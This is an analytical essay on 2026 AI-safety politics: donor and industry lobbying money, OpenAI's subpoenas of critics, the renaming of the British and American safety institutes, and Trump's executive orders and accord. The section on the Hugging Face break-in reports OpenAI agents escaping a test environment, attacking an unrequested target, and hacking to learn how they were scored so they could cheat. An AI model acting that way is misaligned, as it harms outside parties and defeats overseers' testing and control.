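The donors have bought influence too. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that over the past decade they spent hundreds of millions of dollars on groups that urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. This produced a supply of people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. More recently, safety advocates have tried to reach the general public. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with a YouTuber got 1.6 million, and its viewers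 are entitled to know about the payment.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI fits awkwardly with everyone's theory about motive. Campos and Schiff describe a long argument among safety advocates over whether it sped up the technology they feared. The grant's defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some say over how the company approached safety.

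The weakest part of Sacks's case is his claim that the donations changed public opinion. His evidence was a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. China and the United States also differ in their governments, press and recent economic growth, so the gap alone can't show what effect the grants had. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about and defends effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which are not the main topics the billionaires fund. The grants could still have had an effect, since a frightening video about extinction might make someone more suspicious of AI in general. But Sacks would need to show that distrust rose after the donations.

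The Daily Wire had more specific evidence from a researcher, Parker Thayer, who noted that officers of three advocacy groups had shared Coxon's post about his resignation within 15 minutes of its publication. Tallinn had given money to all three groups or their affiliates, including $516,000 to Encode in 2025, and he is a leading investor in Anthropic. Thayer thought this was no coincidence. It may well not have been, because people who work on the same issue and share a funder tend to follow the same news, and some may have known about the resignation in advance.

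None of that shows Tallinn was acting for Anthropic. According to the bulletin, his priorities as a donor include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches. These would restrict Anthropic as well, so supporting them would be an expensive way to protect his investment.

A different conflict of interest may matter more in future. The Next Web cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together have about $370 billion for philanthropy, much of it in shares of the two companies. If they gave away a tenth of this each year, or about $37 billion, safety organisations could expect a share. Their funding would then depend on the value of the companies they examine, which could tempt them to understate the dangers, the opposite of what Sacks fears.

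The charge of paid alarm is also hard to reconcile with the charge of hype. Ball and Bender, who are critics of the technology companies, think talk of extinction makes those companies look more powerful. Sacks, an ally of the industry, thinks the same talk is turning the public against it. If the warnings are good advertising, Moskovitz has been helping the industry, and Sacks has little to complain about. The two views are compatible only if the warnings affect different people differently, perhaps by attracting investors and repelling voters. Critics who use both arguments, as The Daily Wire does, would have to explain which effect is larger.

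### The industry's own campaign money

AI companies' executives and investors have paid for persuasion too. The main industry group, Leading the Future, is a network of super PACs and non-profits that wants light federal regulation in place of varying state laws. NOTUS reports that it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) puts the total above $140 million by April 2026. One affiliate, Build American AI, campaigns against stricter regulation and need not disclose its donors, according to Citation Needed. The New York Post article about the $5.9 billion quotes Build American AI's executive director complaining about the "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism".

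Public First's network, on the other side, supports stricter rules. Anthropic gave Public First's non-profit arm $20 million early in 2026. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that the company had supplied half of the $80 million the group had raised. The table compares the two networks, mostly using the post-election count in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

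| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Anthropic and some of its staff; donors who have not been named |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, many in safe seats, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
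| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him; he lost |

Public First, on the safety side, spent more on these elections than its rival, Leading the Future. But Leading the Future's backers also spend on politics in other ways. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, and the Brockmans $50 million, mostly to help Republicans. They presumably gave some of that for reasons other than AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that they are independent of the campaign groups.

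Much of the advertising had nothing to do with AI. The Los Angeles Times describes commercials that praised one candidate for standing up to drug companies and fighting for local jobs. Both networks spent the money to put friendly politicians in Congress.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI's leaders also suspected that someone was paying their critics. In 2025 the company was fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk, who opposed its plan to become a for-profit company. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) found that at least seven non-profits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas (legal demands for documents) in connection with the case.

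One of them was Encode, which had three full-time employees and had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Calvin says a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Several of the subpoena's nine requests concerned Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Others were for the identity of every Encode donor and for all documents and communications about SB 53, which California's legislature was still debating. Calvin refused to hand over his private communications and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He says Musk has never funded Encode or spoken to it.

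Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, received a similar demand in Oklahoma. OpenAI wanted records of his conversations about its restructuring, including those with journalists, congressional offices and former employees. He said that if the company had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have said "man I wish". Weeks later, he revealed that insurance brokers had refused to cover his organisation because of the news coverage (Landymore, *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*).

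Kwon said that Encode had entered the lawsuit on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was involved. He called subpoenas a routine step in litigation. He said that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, and that this one had telephoned first. He defended the request for "all" documents about SB 53 by saying that lawyers normally begin with broad wording and then negotiate.

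This explains the questions about Musk. OpenAI continued to treat him as a serious threat, and in April 2026 it asked two state attorneys general to investigate him, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). The explanation is less convincing for the questions about SB 53, because OpenAI could have asked only about Musk's involvement in the bill. There was also disagreement inside the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote "this doesn't seem great" and said he might be risking his career.

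Tallinn, who gave money to Encode that year, had invested in Anthropic, which partly answers Kwon's question about competitors but doesn't involve Musk. OpenAI could have found the connection between Encode and the fund that advises Tallinn without sending anyone to Calvin's house, because both organizations name it on their websites.

### What a motive can show

A motive is a reason to check a claim, but it is not evidence that the claim is false. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the roof is unsound. A surveyor who condemns 80 percent of unsound roofs and 20 percent of sound ones then condemns it. The homeowner should now put the chance at about 31 percent. If the verdict instead came from a roofer who wants the work and condemns every roof, it would give the homeowner no information. The chance would stay at 10 percent rather than fall, because the roofer's motive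 doesn't affect the condition of the roof.

Adelstein makes the same point about the donors when he says that rich people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". Their agreement is also only weak evidence that the risk is serious. If Moskovitz's money pays for 50 organisations that repeat one another's estimates, those estimates are not 50 independent assessments.

Motives therefore matter most where people have to take someone's word. Other people can't check a researcher's estimate that extinction is 10 percent likely, so it is reasonable to ask what the researcher gains by giving it. Kantrowitz mentions podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups, but adds that these don't invalidate the warnings. In the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, investigators could examine what the agents did, and their findings are right or wrong regardless of who paid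 for the investigation.

A warning deserves more weight when the speaker stands to lose something by giving it. Pirate Wires (2026) complains that more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the White House to slow their companies down just as the companies' share listings were about to make many of them rich. But a slowdown could reduce the value of those shares, so the timing is also a reason to think the employees were sincere. They could still be wrong, and Ball argues that people in the industry have come to believe a myth.

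The same standard applies to Sacks. While he was advising the White House on AI, he had more than 430 investments in cryptocurrency and AI companies, according to a New York Times investigation that Gizmodo summarises. His claim that state laws are damaging start-ups could still be true, but his investments are a good reason to ask him which start-ups he means and how much the laws have cost them.

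## How companies and governments use and drop the word "safety"

The British government dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute in February 2025, and the American government had done the same by October, when David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. OpenAI, by contrast, was using the word hundreds of times a year on its website, where it hardly ever mentioned ethics.

### OpenAI's vocabulary

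*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) traces OpenAI's public language from December 2015 to July 2025. The researchers collected 424 articles from the news and research pages of OpenAI's website and grouped related words into 75 concepts, such as "safe", "safety" and "safely". They used software to count how often each concept appeared each year, and they read the articles that used a form of "ethics" or carried one of OpenAI's safety tags. The table gives some of their counts.

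| Concept | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Responsible | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles contained "ethics" or a related word such as "unethical", and 11 of those used it just once. The article that used it most announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included the word. OpenAI tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 of them mentioned ethics in the text.

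Wilfley and colleagues think that OpenAI narrowed its moral vocabulary by absorbing ethics into safety and alignment. In their view, talk of safety favours technical and compliance staff, while social scientists and the communities that AI affects lose their say. They accuse the company of "ethics-washing", meaning that it uses ethics to help its reputation and not to limit what it does.

OpenAI's articles use "safety" far more often than "ethics", and flaws in the counting method don't explain the difference. They do limit what else the counts can show. The counts are raw totals, so some of the rise after 2022 may only mean that OpenAI was publishing more. Some uses of "safety" are names, such as Safety Gym, a set of test environments that OpenAI released in 2019. The counts for "ethics" also look slightly low. They add up to 16 over the whole period, but 11 articles with one use and five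 with two or three would make at least 21.

The claim that OpenAI's vocabulary narrowed is more doubtful, because the company had never used the word "ethics" much in the first place. Its articles didn't mention ethics at all from 2015 to 2018, and the seven mentions in 2024 were a record. The change was in how much it wrote about safety and risk.

Wilfley and colleagues also mapped which topics appeared close together on the website, and found that discussions of reliability, governance, security and openness with the public clustered around safety. This looks like the horizontal concept creep that Fearnley and Habli describe, in which "safety" comes to cover subjects that another organisation might call ethics. For example, OpenAI's article about protecting children from sexual abuse discusses an ethical matter under the heading of "child safety". The company may have kept many of the concerns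 and changed the label, and counting the word "ethics" can't show whether it did.

Word counts can mislead when a word has more than one meaning. OpenAI used "policy" 143 times in 2017, more than in any other year, because in machine learning a "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. By 2023, OpenAI mostly used the word to mean rules for people.

The intended audience probably matters too. Wilfley and colleagues found a form of the word "ethics" in 31 of 180 research publications by OpenAI staff, or 17.2 percent, compared with 3.8 percent of the web articles. Two of the three publications that used it most were collaborations with outside partners. The researchers infer that academic readers and collaborators expect some mention of ethics. That seems likely, but research papers are also usually much longer than web posts, so any given word is more likely to appear in them.

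"Ethics-washing" is an odd charge against OpenAI, which barely uses the word "ethics". "Safetywashing" would fit better, but supporting that charge would require evidence about the company's conduct, such as whether it ever delayed a product because of the risks it writes about. Wilfley and colleagues leave it to later research to compare OpenAI's words with its practice. They also studied only one company, so their results can't show whether OpenAI is unusual.

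### Governments adopt the word

In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order with eight principles for AI, the first being that it "must be safe and secure". It required companies to test new models and share the results with the government before release. That November, Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and founded its AI Safety Institute. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes the institute as the world's first with public backing. The American AI Safety Institute was part of the Department of Commerce. Its job was to understand and define the risks of AI and to offer guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

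Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term. Three weeks later, in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he would talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, the theme of an earlier conference. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said it would be won by those who built power plants and chip factories.

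Vance thought heavy regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He advised leaders to be suspicious when a "massive incumbent" asked for safety rules. Sacks later accused Anthropic of this kind of regulatory capture. Vance also objected to "ahistorical social agendas", citing image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. Near the end he added that this didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters".

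Vance's supporters saw his speech as an overdue correction. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* calls Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based" and complains that campaigners had used the earlier summits to try to slow AI down. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, interpreted the speech as a call for Europe to give up its "regressive overemphasis on AI safety", which Hodges thought encouraged censorship.

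Vance's strongest point is that caution has drawbacks, which people at an international meeting about danger may forget. But he grouped very different things together. A listener who disliked the picture of George Washington could conclude that it was a reason not to test whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent.

More than 60 countries signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025). Britain didn't sign either. It said the statement did too little about national security and denied that its decision had anything to do with the United States (Newsday, 2025).

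### Two institutes get new names

Three days after Vance's speech, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start.

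Those statements are consistent only if the institute had never done much about bias. Brent Mittelstadt's complaint in 2023 that the Bletchley summit had ignored the harms of existing systems suggests that it may not have. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* described a bigger change, because it treated misinformation from chatbots and the effects of AI on society as part of "safety". Kyle (2025) said in a letter to the chair of Parliament's science and technology committee that his department was handling bias elsewhere, for example through a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also thought the new name was closer to what the public expected of such a body.

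In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. He was more combative than Kyle. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" used "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence, he promised to keep AI systems secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called this language somewhat contradictory and read the change as a move from safety to secure innovation.

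| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Main work under the new name | Research on the most serious risks, including tests of open and closed models | Voluntary agreements with developers, and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers |
| New emphasis | A criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office | Comparing American and foreign systems, and resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation |
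| What officials ruled out | A focus on bias or freedom of speech | Limits on innovators in the name of security |

The American centre's tasks overlap considerably with those of a safety institute. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the centre as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". That reading was hopeful, because a body that is the industry's main contact in government and also defends it against foreign regulators might find it awkward to publish bad news about an American model.

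"Security" is arguably the more accurate word for much of this work, since engineers usually reserve "safety" for unintended harm. It fits less well with the risks that Kyle, at the end of his letter, said might come "from the models themselves" and not just from people who misuse them. An AI agent that escapes from a test without anyone's help is a safety problem in the engineers' sense. Kyle wanted the institute to keep such dangers in mind despite its new name. Lutnick's statement mentions "covert, malicious behavior" by AI systems, but only those made by America's adversaries.

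### "Woke AI"

In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) lists it among Trump's earlier AI measures. That month he also presented his AI Action Plan at a Washington event called "Winning the AI Race". In *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, Goldman (2025) described the event as a victory lap for accelerationists. Her headline grouped ethics, safety and "woke AI" as things the new agenda had left behind.

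The attendee at the 2024 White House committee meeting had told Albergotti they feared something close to this. Goldman observed that the new agenda had displaced both the experts on algorithmic fairness and the researchers who warned of extinction. The two groups had long disagreed about priorities, but that made no difference to the agenda's supporters, who wanted neither group's rules.

The phrase "woke AI" reflected a reasonable complaint. An image generator that gets George Washington's race wrong has made an error, and companies were partly to blame for the backlash because they had treated such choices as part of safety. But the complaint has no bearing on tests for hacking or weapons. The administration's rhetoric had combined the two issues, but its decisions treated them separately, and Lutnick had kept those tests a month earlier.

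Both sides also said they were against bias, but ethics researchers usually mean discrimination against groups of people. Vance meant political slant when he promised in Paris that American AI would be "free from ideological bias".

Goldman doubted that either camp would return to influence through philosophical arguments. She thought it more likely that something would go wrong and the public would push back.

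### The reversal after Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of Claude Mythos because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the chief executives of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the model. The White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120.

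Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that by May, officials were discussing government reviews of new models before release, a Biden-era idea that some of them had mocked. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models, which CAISI, the former safety institute, would test. Columnist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thought the administration had finally learned that safety concerns were "no mere hand-wringing".

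Mythos was probably not the only cause. In *AI*, The Week's round-up of commentary, Tina Nguyen of The Verge also points to new regulations abroad and the departure of Sacks, who had left his White House post in March. The administration was also divided. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested a system like the one for approving new drugs. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked him.

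Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May that would have let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support. Trump called off the ceremony a few hours before it was due to start. He told reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China and everyone else (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

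Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all called Trump to object, according to Kahn. Sacks argued that a voluntary system would become a licensing system in practice, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that the draft already ruled out mandatory licences. This answers only part of his objection, because one president's order can't bind the next, and a company might not feel free to refuse a request from the government that buys its products.

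Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June, without a ceremony. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* notes that the White House never released the May draft, but Politico had published a leaked copy. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) found the signed order nearly identical to that copy. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences. The signed order would give the government 30 days with a model instead of the draft's 90, though some in the industry had pushed for 14, and it adds the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult.

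The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) uses "security" in its title and throughout, but doesn't contain the word "safety". Reporters used "safety" anyway, including in the headline of Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Vance had also used the word in May, when he was asked about models that might pose security risks and said the administration was "trying to balance that safety against innovation".

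The White House insisted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", which it said would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. But he worried that the director of the National Security Agency, who decides which models qualify, could use that power against companies in conflict with the government, such as Anthropic. Anthropic and the government were already in court over a Pentagon contract. Kahn gives some grounds for the worry, noting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and the British institute, yet the American government had watched its release less closely.

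In August an official told reporters that the voluntary testing framework was ready, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Later that month, the same month he posted about an AI "hoax", Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of all this. They also promised to stop their models from hacking into other systems, as models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had done or tried to do during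 tests. The accord creates no legal duties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

### Did the names follow the policy?

In the United States, names and policy mostly didn't change together. The largest policy change came in January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but the AI Safety Institute kept its name until June. When officials wanted tests again in 2026, they gave the work to the renamed centre and didn't change its name again. Both policy changes were larger than any that came with the new name.

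The British institute's name change is an even poorer guide to its work, which seems to have carried on much as before. In The Week's round-up, Parmy Olson of Bloomberg calls the institute the best-funded AI vetting agency in the world and the only government agency that Anthropic trusted with Mythos. Kahn reports that Anthropic had shared the model with the American government too, so "only" goes too far. Still, the institute clearly kept testing advanced models after it dropped "safety" from its name.

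When the institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names, the official idea of harm also narrowed. Biden's officials had treated discrimination as a safety issue, and neither renamed institute does. The change therefore confirmed to ethics researchers that officials had lost interest in their concerns, even if the institutes had never spent much time on bias. It changed much less for people worried about bioweapons.

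The shift to "security" also brought in different people and more secrecy. The June order has the NSA set the threshold with a classified test and doesn't mention CAISI. Kahn notes that CAISI's experts don't necessarily have access to classified information, and the intelligence agencies know more about hacking. Some of the secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into banks would help thieves. But outside researchers can't check a test they aren't allowed to see, or tell whether officials have treated two companies alike.

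The threshold depends only on a model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks. A model that deceived its users, or could provide extensive information about pathogens, would not meet the threshold if it was mediocre at hacking. The September accord comes closer to what safety researchers have asked for, since it covers alignment as well as biological and chemical dangers. But it is weaker in other ways. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common testing method or auditor, so each company can choose its own.

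On the day he signed the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed. The order gave officials 60 days to propose a definition of the new term.

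## September 2026: from one resignation to a presidential "hoax"

Trump publicly called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, then signed the accord on "super intelligence" two weeks later. The dispute behind both events began in July with a break-in by OpenAI's models, and one researcher's resignation brought it to a mass audience.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test in a closed environment, two of OpenAI's most advanced models, working as a large group of agents, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*). METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's invitation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to learn how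 the test calculated their scores so that they could cheat, as the Czech site SMARTmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it wasn't the only one. PBS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had got out of test environments and into real computer systems. Both companies paused some testing while they added safeguards.

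People disagreed about what had gone wrong. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) blamed the humans in charge, who had encouraged this sort of behaviour and then stopped watching. Negligence explains how the agents were able to attack, but not why hundreds of them chose a target nobody had asked them to attack. The column also said the agents had remained under their handlers' control, which is hard to accept when OpenAI learned of the break-in from the victim.

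Trump's first response was fairly mild. In late July he told a reporter, "We're looking at controls," but said he didn't want restrictions that would put the United States behind China and that the country had "to be careful in both ways". His administration had already blocked two Anthropic models for several weeks in June on national security grounds, so he seemed to accept then that some models could be dangerous.

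Staff at the AI companies were more worried. In July, more than 1,100 of them, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The Next Web later reported about 1,400 signatures. The letter made news, but a post by one of their colleagues in September had a much greater effect.

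### Jacob Coxon resigns

Jacob Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He had spent three years at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic in July 2026, according to TechSpot. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself.

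The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake. Some of the coverage made his criticism sound like an accusation of fraud.

He also tried to preempt the charge of hype, writing that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who thought he was advertising Anthropic, though it doesn't show whether he was right about extinction.

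Several colleagues publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, repeated his estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade. He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. Joe Benton, a third colleague, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

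Coxon's colleagues were well placed to confirm his claim about what people at Anthropic believed. Their agreement with his other claim, that AI is likely to kill everyone, is weaker evidence, because they work together and hear the same arguments.

Coxon had also said very little about how AI would end humanity. Fortune (2026) carried an AI reporter's complaint that this was one more doomsday post that left the public anxious and unsure what to do. Coxon later admitted that he needed to "work on" explaining how it would happen, and said specific scenarios were very difficult to convey, according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*.

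Coxon's message was already familiar inside the companies. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), in The Irish Times, quotes one Anthropic employee who wrote to colleagues, "Jacob took the group chat public." The newspaper spoke to a dozen employees across Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, and found that some were now urging their executives to pause. Anthropic responded to the resignation by saying that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. TechCentral.ie's columnist did not find this reassuring, because Anthropic had declined to give its newest model, Mythos 5.1, to the British AI Security Institute for testing before release.

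### Why this warning spread

Coxon's post got more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with earlier warnings from people who had left AI companies. Jan Leike's 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI made a nearly identical complaint and got 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" got about a million. Geoffrey Hinton, far more eminent than any of them, left Google in 2023.

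Lichtenberg offers two explanations. By September many Americans already resented the AI industry because of its data centres, which they blamed for rising electricity bills. Over the summer, governors of both parties who had once welcomed data centres had moved to pause or restrict them. Hinton had no such resentment to draw on when he spoke out in 2023.

His other explanation is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an *availability cascade*. A claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, so more of them repeat it, which makes it seem more plausible still. This can happen to a true claim as easily as to a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is almost no evidence of whether he was right. The same goes for Sharma's small audience in February.

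The two explanations are compatible, because a resentful audience would make a cascade easier to start. Lichtenberg puts less weight on a third possibility, that the summer's break-ins had given people a better reason to listen. In 2024 Leike asked readers to imagine systems escaping control, but by the time people read Coxon, two companies had just announced that some systems had done so.

The warning also introduced p(doom) to people who had never heard of it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic among millions of people who learned that researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent. Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development, and in Britain a former Treasury minister proposed a treaty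 on superintelligence.

### Amodei asks for a slower pace

On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), explaining why he had changed his mind about the speed of development. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. He warned that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

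His other reason was the Hugging Face break-in. He argued that a group of more capable agents that behaved just as badly could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that in six to twelve months such a group might use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Some experts told Gulf News that this was far-fetched because the internet is so fragmented.

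Amodei didn't want companies to stop training models. "Pacing" meant giving them enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders to confirm that they had done so. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
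2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competitors who agree to slow down together may break competition law.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify them.

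He still thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. By 2026, in his view, there was something to study, so an extra year or two could be very useful. Supporters of the pause letter could answer that the 2023 pause was meant for writing shared safety protocols, which might then have been in place before July.

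The other companies' leaders quickly agreed with Amodei, but didn't all agree to the same thing. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He had already told his staff that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also gave his support. Elon Musk endorsed the idea but thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

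Musk's version would not address Amodei's main worry. If models are dangerous partly because they help build their successors, most of that work happens inside the company, so delaying release would not slow it.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought even Amodei's version was too weak. He said the companies exaggerated how much of the problem was coordination, since any of them could stop on its own. Amodei would answer that a careful company that stops alone gives the lead to a less careful one. That may well be true, but a company that wanted to carry on would make the same argument.

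Anthropic announced that some of the evaluators for the first step would come from Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture. More than 100 people who work on AI signed a letter asking for outside evaluators to be meaningfully independent of the companies they inspect.

China's response was hostile. Amodei had asked for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This isn't surprising, because Amodei's essay asked China both to cooperate on safety and to accept a permanent disadvantage.

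### The "hoax" posts

Trump had been dismissive before the essay appeared. By 11 September he had said he had no concerns about extinction, according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026). On Monday 14 September he wrote in a series of Truth Social posts that AI "taking over the World" was "a HOAX" and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. He thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the country had one.

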